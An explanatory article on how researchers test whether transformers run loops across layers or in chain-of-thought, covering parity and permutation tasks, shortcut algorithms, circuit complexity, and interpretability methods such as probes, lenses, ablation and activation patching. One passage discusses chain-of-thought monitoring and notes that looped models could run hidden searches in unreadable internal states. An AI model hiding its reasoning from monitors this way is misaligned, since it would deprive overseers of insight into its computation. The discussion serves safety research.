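# How researchers test whether a trained transformer runs a loop

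## What would it mean for a transformer to run a loop?

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In programming, a loop is an instruction to repeat an operation, each time on the previous result. Transformers often give right answers to problems that a programmer would solve with a loop, such as following a long chain of directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned, have developed experiments to test whether a given model reaches those answers by looping.

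### The parts of a transformer

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

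A layer has two parts. The first consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and at each earlier one. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score for how well they match, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies information from that token. If the weights are equal, it averages the values at all positions so far.

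The second part is a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

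x' = x + Attention(x)

x'' = x' + MLP(x')

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

A transformer's number of layers does not change with the difficulty of the question. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, so every token it generates gets 96 rounds of attention and feed-forward processing. Within one such pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that first appears at layer 60 can reach layer 10 only if the model writes it down as a token, which becomes input to the next pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on how many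 elementary operations, such as an addition or a multiplication, can follow one another between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length. The model performs far more operations than that per token, but most of them happen in parallel.

### Iterative algorithms

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, give the definition of a loop that suits this setting. An iterative algorithm takes a sequence of inputs x_1, x_2, and so on, starts from some initial state s_0, and updates the state by the same rule at every step:

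s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)

The state is the information the algorithm carries from one step to the next, and F is the rule that updates it. In a finite-state machine, F is the transition function.

The standard small example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The state is a single bit, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and it starts at 0. The update rule flips the state if the next input is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On the input 0 1 1 0 1, the algorithm runs as follows.

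| Step t | Old state s_{t-1} | Input x_t | New state s_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final state is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. The state takes up one bit however long the input is. In this procedure, each step must wait for the previous one to finish, but parity can also be computed without this requirement.

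Parity is slightly unusual because the order of the inputs makes no difference. Cabannes and colleagues also used a rule in which it does: multiply the state by the input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 11. Starting from 0, the inputs 2 then 3 lead to 4, while 3 then 2 lead to 3. Other tasks supply no new input along the way. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave their models a start node, a number of hops, and a list of arrows that link 16 nodes into one cycle. The state is the current node, and the update rule is "follow the arrow". In one of their examples, the walk starts at node 3, passes through 11, 6 and 2, and ends at 9.

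### Where a loop could live

A transformer could run such an algorithm in its own output. The text a model writes between the question and the answer is called a chain of thought, and each of its tokens can store a state. For the parity example, Cabannes and colleagues would have the model read 0 1 1 0 1 and an end-of-input marker, then write 0 1 0 0 1, the last column of the table. To write each new token, the model only needs to find the previous state and the matching input and apply F once. A shallow model can therefore carry out many steps, as long as it may write many tokens. However, the state must fit into tokens, which Cabannes and colleagues regard as a shortcoming of the architecture.

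The loop could also run up through the layers within a single pass. In the direct version, described in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), layer t performs step t. Five inputs then take five layers, and a 96-layer model can perform at most 96 steps. Training would also have to build the same operation separately in each layer, because every layer of an ordinary transformer, which researchers call untied in this context, has its own weights.

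A looped transformer removes that difficulty by design. It sends the residual stream through one block of layers, feeds the result back into the same block, and repeats. Sesodia and colleagues write the two designs side by side:

looped: x^(t) = f(x^(t-1) + τ_t), with the same f at every pass

untied: h^(l) = g_l(h^(l-1)), with a different g at every layer

The term τ_t is a learned vector that marks which pass the model is on. A four-layer block applied eight times has an effective depth of 32, the number of layer applications in one forward pass. In Sesodia and colleagues' experiments, such a model had 3.22 million parameters, while an untied 32-layer model had 25.72 million. Reusing a block this way goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, classify it as vertical recurrence, to distinguish it from networks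 that carry a hidden state from token to token.

A looped transformer always runs a loop in the trivial sense that its code contains one, but researchers want to know whether each pass carries out a step of a procedure that solves the problem. The alternative Sesodia and colleagues describe is that the model merely simulates a deeper untied stack with fewer parameters. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points to another possibility, that a model may do all its useful computation in the first few passes.

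### What a claim of looping has to show

Long before transformers, philosophers asked what it takes for a brain, or any physical system, to implement an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an answer in terms of cause and effect. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to something in the system, and changing that something must have the effect that the algorithm predicts. For a loop, this means that the intermediate states must exist, the same operation must produce each state from the last, and the answer must depend on these states.

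The first requirement is existence. If a model solves 0 1 1 0 1 by the algorithm in the table, something in its text or its residual stream must hold the values 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1 after the five steps. Researchers look for these values with a decoding rule, which has to be simple. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues which shows that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted decoding would let researchers find any algorithm for a task in any network that solves it. They would learn very little about the network from such a finding, so most work in the field uses linear decoding.

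To count as the same operation, each step must compute the same function of the state. Two layers with quite different weights can do this, and identical weights do not guarantee it, because what a block computes also depends on its input vector. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) gives an example from a looped transformer trained to follow a path of eight steps through a graph. On one walk the model's intermediate answers advanced by about one node per pass, and on another by about two. Advancing two nodes on every pass would also be a fixed rule, since it is F applied twice, but the rate varied within this single model.

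Researchers can test dependence by changing the state and seeing how the model's answer changes. Suppose a researcher changes the state after step 3 of the parity example from 0 to 1. The remaining inputs are 0 and 1, so the state should stay at 1 and then change to 0, and the model should answer "even". This is more specific than predicting that the model will get worse, because it specifies which wrong answer the model should give. If the model still answers "odd", the decoded value was a by-product and played no part in the result.

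Correct answers don't show that a model runs a loop, because a model can score perfectly on parity without meeting any of these requirements. It can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even, without computing a running parity. Liu and colleagues show that a single layer is enough. An attention head with equal weights computes the proportion of 1s, and the feed-forward layer converts it into even or odd. For five-bit inputs, the model could also memorise all 32 cases.

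Correct intermediate steps are better evidence of a loop, but they are not conclusive either. A model that writes out 0 1 0 0 1 might produce each bit by recounting the input up to that point, without using the bit it wrote before. Cabannes and colleagues designed a two-layer mechanism for applying F to the previous written state, but found that a model with only one layer could also learn to write correct parity sequences, so it must have used a different method.

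Research on game-playing agents faces the same problem. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network (not a transformer) that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Agents of this type had outperformed systems with explicit planning and improved further with extra computation. Planning would explain this behaviour, but so might complex learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore decoded the agent's intended moves for each square of the board from its internal activations, tracked how these plans formed and changed during the computation, and confirmed that altering a plan altered what the agent did. Their procedure is close to the three requirements above, with plans in place of states.

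The distinction matters partly because a real procedure should extend to cases outside the training data. A model that has learned the parity update can in principle handle any string for which it has enough steps, whereas Liu and colleagues found that models trained to solve such tasks in few layers did poorly on lengths they had not seen. The distinction also matters for oversight, because developers monitor language models partly by reading their chain of thought, and this works better if long reasoning has to pass through the text. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the amount of step-by-step computation between readable tokens in a standard transformer is proportional to the number of layers. A looped transformer can increase this amount by adding passes, and its intermediate states are vectors that nobody can read directly. It could run a search or an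 optimisation in those states without any sign of it in the text it writes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures for this reason.

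## How can a transformer get the right answer without looping?

A transformer has three alternatives to running a loop. It can store the answers in its weights, apply a rule of thumb, or compute the exact answer by a parallel method with far fewer sequential steps. Composing permutations, a task researchers in this field often use, shows how the three differ.

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and each move swaps either the left two cups or the right two. The model has to give the cups' current order, called the state, after a long series of moves. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, and the set of these rearrangements is called S3. S4 contains the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and S5 the 120 rearrangements of five. Each of these sets is a group because doing one rearrangement after another always gives a rearrangement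 in the same set, and each rearrangement has an inverse that undoes it.

A lookup table needs one entry for every sequence of moves. Eight moves with two options each give 256 sequences, which a small network could memorise. A hundred moves give more than 10^30, so a model that gets unseen sequences of that length right must be computing something.

A heuristic is a rule that is often right on the training data but is not a correct algorithm for the task. For the cups, one crude heuristic is to count the swaps. Each swap changes the order from one of ABC, BCA and CAB to one of ACB, BAC and CBA, or the reverse. After an even number of swaps, the order must be one of the first three, so a guess among them is right a third of the time, compared with a sixth of the time for a guess among all six.

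Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found transformers that do much the same. On A4, the group of the 12 even permutations of four objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce), a four-layer model identified the right class of four states 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. It gave the four states in that class almost equal probabilities. For several groups, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions, as expected from a method that ignores order. Even after five million updates on S4, a model tracked the exact state reliably for only the first nine moves. At later positions it still identified whether the permutation was even or odd, but it picked the right one of the 12 candidates about one time in 12.

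The third alternative is an exact parallel method, which Liu and colleagues call a shortcut. Machine-learning researchers often use that word for a spurious cue that a model exploits, but Liu and colleagues use it for a network that gives the correct state for every input sequence and whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. A shallow network that memorised every case would also fit this definition, so they also require the width to grow no faster than a polynomial in the sequence length and the numbers of states and input symbols. This excludes lookup tables for long sequences.

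### Combining the moves first

Composition is associative, so one can find the effect of three moves by combining the first two and then adding the third, or by combining the last two and putting the first in front. This makes a parallel method possible.

Three cups start in the order ABC and go through eight moves: left, right, left, right, left, left, right, left. "Left" swaps the left two cups and "right" swaps the right two. A loop passes through the orders BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB, CAB and CBA and ends at BCA. Composing the eight permutations this way takes seven compositions, and each has to wait for the one before. An associative scan instead starts by composing neighbouring pairs. Each result in the table shows what a group of moves would do to cups in the order ABC.

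| Round | Moves combined | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | BCA, BCA, ABC, CAB |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | CAB, CAB |
| 3 | 1–8 | BCA |

The scan also performs seven compositions, but it does four at once in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. A hundred moves take seven rounds and a thousand take ten. The scan produces some intermediate results that the loop never computes, such as the combined effect of moves 5 to 8, and researchers can look for these inside a model.

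Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run such a scan for any finite-state machine. They treat each input as a function that maps every old state to a new one, and the network stores that function as a list of the new states. Composing functions is associative even when they are irreversible, as when a walker bumps into a wall. In the first layer, each position combines its own function with the previous position's. In the second layer, it combines the result with the one two places back, and in the third with the one four places back, so after three layers each position covers up to eight inputs. One attention head copies the position's own list, another retrieves the earlier list, and the MLP composes the two. For T inputs, the network needs log2 T layers, rounded up, and its MLP width grows with the square of the number of states.

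### Problems that need a fixed number of layers

Some problems need fewer layers still, because an attention head can add up values from all earlier positions at once. This makes the one-layer solution to parity possible. The proportion of 1s is not enough to determine parity, because 3/5 means three 1s after five inputs but six after ten. Liu and colleagues therefore add a dummy token at the start that absorbs a varying share of the attention, so that the head outputs the number of 1s divided by 2T at every position, where T is the maximum length. The MLP then maps 0, 1/(2T), 2/(2T) and so on to even, odd, even and so on, which is reduction modulo 2. In this construction the MLP uses a few neurons for each possible count, so the width grows with T while the depth stays at one layer.

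A single layer can also handle a memory unit, whose state is the last value an input wrote to it. An attention head only has to put all its weight on the most recent write.

Together, these two components can handle more complicated tasks. Consider a train on a circular track with four stations and two commands, "advance" and "reverse direction". The train's position depends on the order of the commands, not just on how many there are of each. The number of reversals so far, modulo 2, gives the train's direction at every moment. Each "advance" then counts as +1 or -1, and the sum of these steps modulo 4 gives the station. One layer can compute the first sum and the next layer the second, however many commands there are.

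Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite-state machine can be decomposed in this way, into a cascade in which each component reads the outputs of those before it. The components are memory units and simple groups, which, like prime numbers, cannot be factored further. A machine is called solvable if the only groups in its cascade are counters modulo a prime. Liu and colleagues used the theorem to show that a transformer can simulate any solvable machine with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. Their general bound on the transformer's width grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, so the result is better evidence of what is possible in principle than of what a network of ordinary size would do.

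Researchers found a much smaller solution for one family of machines, called gridworlds. A gridworld is a line of squares on which a walker moves left or right, staying put when it hits a wall. The transformer's first layer adds up the moves as if there were no walls. The second layer finds the last time the walker was at a wall, after which the running sum tracks the walker's movement correctly.

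Suppose the squares are numbered 0 to 3 and the walker starts at 0, moves right four times and then left twice. The running sums are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, while the true positions are 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Counting back from the end, the method takes the shortest stretch whose sums include four different values, one for each square, which here is the whole sequence. It then compares the latest occurrences of the highest and lowest sums. The highest sum, 4, came later than the lowest, so the walker was at the right-hand wall when the sum was 4. The sum has since fallen by two, which puts the walker on square 1. Two attention layers are enough to do this on a line of any length, though the second layer needs more heads for a longer line. The second layer's MLP must also either be very wide or include an operation that takes a maximum.

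### The barrier at five objects

S3 and S4 break down into counters, but S5 does not. It contains A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which is simple (it can't be broken down further) and is not a counter. The log-depth scan still works for S5. It is not known whether a fixed number of layers could be enough for inputs of every length, because that depends on an open problem about circuits.

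A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, using gates with a small, fixed number of inputs. TC0 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve at constant depth, using gates that can take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are 1. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers expect that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, but nobody has proved it.

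David Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations in S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1. For inputs of length T, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width, whose numbers have about log T bits, can only solve problems in TC0. If it could compose permutations in S5 at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be equal. Liu and colleagues proved that this barrier applies to all non-solvable machines. The barrier doesn't rule out a seven-layer model that handles 100 inputs, because it applies only as the input length grows without limit.

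*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes this result more precise for an idealised transformer, in which each head averages equally over the positions that match best. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this model can solve a finite-state problem at all lengths exactly when the problem is solvable in the group-theory sense. The paper also translates the hierarchy into program code. Setting a constant, overwriting a variable with a new value and adding 5 to a variable all lead to solvable problems, while swapping the values of variables can lead to S5, which is not solvable. The paper places softmax transformers with lower numerical precision in much smaller classes, so real transformers may fall well short of the ideal.

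### What Liu and colleagues' models learned

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether training can find them. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 19 finite-state machines. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on fresh random sequences of 100 inputs. The models had to output the state at every position in a single pass. Liu and colleagues did 20 training runs for each machine at each depth and measured accuracy as the share of positions a model got right on new sequences.

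| Machine | Fewest layers for over 99% in the best run | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with 9 squares | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Train on 4 stations (D8) | 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
| A5 | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| A4 | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| S4 | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| S5 | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

The best runs exceeded 99% accuracy on all 19 machines. These models had at most 16 layers for 100 steps, so none of them can have performed one step per layer. The required depth generally followed the theory, with gridworlds easy and large groups hard. One exception was A4, which needed more layers than A5, the larger group that contains it. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may have given the models more informative training labels.

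The median runs show that training was unreliable. On parity, the median one-layer model reached 56.4%, little better than chance, although an exact one-layer solution exists. Zhang and Li's results on S4 also look less surprising because they used mostly four-layer models, and the best of Liu and colleagues' four-layer models reached only 27.1% on S4.

High accuracy does not show which shortcut a model found. Liu and colleagues examined the attention patterns of some gridworld models and found first-layer heads that averaged over all positions and last-layer heads that focused on the walker's latest contact with a wall. This is consistent with their two-step construction, but they did not claim that the networks implemented all of it.

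They also trained models on parity with 40-bit sequences in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them with the probability of a 1 varied from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell as the number of 1s moved away from what was common in training. This suggests that the models count the 1s, because a model that counts needs to have learned the right answer for each count, and strings with, say, 35 ones were rare in training. A model that flips a single bit at each step would have no trouble with such a string.

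Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, in tests of up to 128 inputs. This was partly because the models had not been trained on position numbers above 40. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but did not restore perfect accuracy. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a state from one input to the next, kept perfect accuracy throughout.

Liu and colleagues also steered a transformer towards the loop. They used a scratchpad, an early name for a chain of thought, in which the correct state follows each input in the training text. At test time, the model fills in the states itself, one by one. The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer sequences, since a model can ignore the written states and keep counting. They then added a bias that gives more attention weight to recent tokens, which include the previous state and the current input. With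 both changes, the transformer was accurate on longer sequences and on unusual proportions of 1s. It also lost the shortcut's speed, because T inputs now took T successive passes.

### Which shortcuts can training find?

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) has since given theoretical support to part of the scratchpad result. It proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to track states in problems as hard as S5 if the model writes out its steps. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only problems in TC0, such as parity.

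The evidence on transformers that answer in a single pass is less encouraging than the best runs of 2022. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also reports training 275-million-parameter models on sequences of 8 to 256 variable updates. Transformers learned to track constants and overwritten variables at those lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer sequences. In the better of two designs, it fell at about ten times the training length. When the updates included swaps, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a similar failure on S5 for transformers with two and six layers.

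A transformer's accuracy depends heavily on how many of the intermediate states it sees in training. Liu and colleagues gave their models the correct state at every position. When they hid a growing share of the states, the transformers' accuracy on S5 fell, but an LSTM's did not. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on counters modulo n and S3, giving them only the final state after 15 to 25 steps. The models failed to learn these tasks, but they succeeded when the training text contained every intermediate state. The researchers then deleted these states a few at a time as training continued, and many models, including some with a single layer, learned to give the right final state without writing any steps.

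For parity over an unknown subset of the bits, they proved that this gradual method works for a simplified one-layer transformer, although learning the same function from final answers alone is computationally hard. So a network may be able to represent a shortcut but fail to learn it unless the training builds up to it gradually.

Shortcuts for counters modulo 11 and 13 were harder to reach than those for counters modulo 14, 15 and 16. A count modulo 14 splits into separate counts modulo 2 and modulo 7, which a small network can represent more compactly. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this explains the difference. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training favours such algebraic solutions over a scan or a sequential method.

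The models that had learned to answer without writing out their steps also had the weakness Liu and colleagues had found. They were often perfect on familiar inputs but less accurate when the inputs had an unusual total, and for some counters, accuracy on those unusual inputs fell further with each written step removed. The written loop also didn't seem to turn into a loop across layers. For a counter modulo 7 over 25 steps, Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters. The 25-layer networks had a layer for every step, but they learned to answer directly less often than the shallower, wider ones.

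## What can attention maps, ablation, patching and probes establish?

Comparing accuracy across depths, as Tsilivis and colleagues did, gives only indirect evidence about what happens inside a model. Researchers can get more direct evidence by using attention maps, probes and the logit lens to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can also change activations and see how the output responds, through ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing.

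### Attention maps

An attention map is the table of one head's softmax weights on one input, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can read from. Researchers only have to run the model and record the table. A head that always put its weight on the previous state and the current input would be consistent with the model running a loop. However, the map shows only where the head reads, not what it copies from there or whether later layers use it.

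Many early studies treated attention maps as explanations of a model's decisions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two 2019 experiments that undermined this view. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing strongly attended words often changed little.

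*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took the criticism further with a task with a well-known step-by-step solution. The models had to predict the closing bracket in strings such as [()], with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. An iterative algorithm would keep a stack of open brackets as its state, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. One might therefore expect a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such heads.

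Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can handle bracket strings of any length with uniform attention, which puts equal weight on all positions so far. The contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out in the sum, so only the brackets that are still open affect the result.

The researchers then trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points. The models were at least 97% accurate, but most of their attention maps did not look like a stack, and the maps differed greatly from one model to another. The average sum of squared differences between two maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth. These models were much less accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those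 in training, so they had not fully learned the task. But uniform attention works at every length, so a map with no visible structure doesn't rule out a correct algorithm.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal state. To look for a running parity, they run the model on thousands of strings, record the residual stream at one layer and position, and label each recording with the correct parity at that point. They train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, so high accuracy means the quantity is easy to read from them.

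In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used linear probes on a six-layer model that finds paths through trees. The input lists each arrow in the tree as two tokens, the source node followed by the target node. At the target token, a probe for the whole arrow had an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the source token, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because attention cannot look ahead to the target. These results suggest that the first layer copies the source node's name to the target position.

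Like any decoding rule, a probe that is too flexible may compute the parity itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced a control for this in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe were 95% accurate on the real labels and 90% accurate on random ones, it could fit almost any labels, so the 95% would be weak evidence that the transformer represents the real ones.

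Good selectivity still leaves open whether the model uses the information. A residual stream can contain leftovers from earlier layers that no later layer reads. In amnesic probing, researchers delete what the probe found and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. If w is the direction that a yes-or-no probe reads and h is the activation, they replace h with

h' = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w. If the model gets worse, it probably used the information, although the deletion may also have damaged something else stored in the same direction. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

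### The logit lens

The logit lens involves no training. Researchers take the residual stream h at layer l and multiply it by W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final state into a score for each token:

logits_l = W_U h_l

Researchers usually apply the model's final normalisation step before scoring tokens at each layer. Suppose a model has to follow a path from node 3 through 11, 6 and 2 to node 9. If 11, 6, 2 and 9 became the top-scoring tokens in that order in successive layers, that would suggest the model follows the path step by step.

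If the intermediate nodes did not appear in the logit lens, that would be much weaker evidence, because middle layers may store a node in a format that W_U cannot read. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a separate learned correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output. Barez and colleagues warn that this can hide intermediate steps, and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips them more often than the logit lens does. The tuned lens is therefore a poor choice for finding a loop.

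The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead estimates how a small change to the activation would affect the model's final states at the current and later positions. It has been more useful on multi-step problems, but mainly in the middle of the network, roughly between 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the other lenses, it decodes what an activation could contribute, and researchers have to intervene to find out whether the activation does contribute it.

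### Ablation

In an ablation, researchers overwrite the output of a component, such as an attention head, and measure how much the model's performance drops. A clear drop shows that the behaviour depends on something in that output, but doesn't show what that something is.

The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zeros. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 to the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that most of them contributed little. But if zero is far from a head's normal output, later layers receive input unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation substitutes its output on another input. Both keep the model closer to its usual states and remove only the information that varies between inputs.

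Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation can change the answer. One of their test cases was a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One connection into its attention head matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same for every input, so a resampling ablation of the connection does no harm, while a zero ablation destroys the information. Whether the connection belongs to the mechanism depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

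Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because later layers may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer by resampling and measured how far the score fell. Without compensation, the score should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than that contribution.

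When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, later layers changed their behaviour. Attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. In a model that runs a loop across its layers, another layer might redo a step that researchers removed.

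### Activation patching

Activation patching is a resampling ablation with a chosen second input. Researchers pick a clean input and a corrupted one that differs in some relevant way and has a different answer. They run the model on both and store the activations. Then they run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run.

They often measure the result by the logit difference, which is the score of the clean input's answer minus the score of the corrupted input's answer. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the inputs are two parity strings that differ in the third bit. The patch replaces the activation that is supposed to hold the state after step 3.

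| Run | Input | State after step 3 | Logit difference, odd − even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 1 1 0 1 | 0 | +4 |
| Corrupted | 0 1 0 0 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Patched | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0, from the clean run | +2 |

The normalised logit difference expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

In the example, this is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The patch changed the model's answer from "even" to "odd" and closed three quarters of the gap. The rest of the information may reach the output by another path.

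If the model ran the loop and stored each state in a single place, patching the state after any one of steps 3, 4 and 5 would give a score of 1. Those three scores would add up to 3, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the activation contributes 75% of the result.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, as above, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary. The results can differ if two heads carry the same state and either is enough, because restoring one head repairs the answer but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

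A high score shows that the activation carries some difference between the two inputs that affects the answer, but it may not be the difference the researchers had in mind. The two strings in the table differ in their running parity after step 3, but also in their number of 1s, so an activation that held a running count could also score high. The score is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is then close to zero. With logit differences of +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +4 and −4, a patched value of +0.5 would give a score of 3.

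### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing starts from an explicit hypothesis about what an activation represents. If it represents only the running parity, then its value after 0 1 1 should be interchangeable with its value after 0 0 0, since both contain an even number of 1s. Researchers swap activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Brinkmann and colleagues write the recovery score in terms of the loss, a measure of prediction error:

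recovery = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. If these losses were 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, the recovery would be (1.0 − 3.0) / (0.5 − 3.0) = 0.8.

Brinkmann and colleagues suspected that the attention head in each layer of their tree model after the first moves one step from the goal towards the root. The output of the head in layer 4 would then encode the node three steps above the goal. Swapping that output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect performance, however much the trees differ elsewhere. Such swaps preserved close to 100% of the performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence,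 so those heads must do something else there.

The method is stronger than ordinary patching because researchers must specify which differences between inputs don't matter. But a swap also has little or no effect on the output if the model never uses the activation, or if the two activations were almost identical, as can happen once a looped model has settled on its answer. Researchers therefore need to check that swapping non-equivalent activations changes the output. In the most rigorous version, they also treat every path through the network separately and scramble those that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider this version often impractical.

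### How far circuit scores depend on the method

Researchers often combine these tools to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections thought to carry out a task. They test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. The best-known example, which Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2023, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In their test, the circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names.

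Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method. They ablated connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with resampled values instead of means, or ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Depending on the combination, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. It also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

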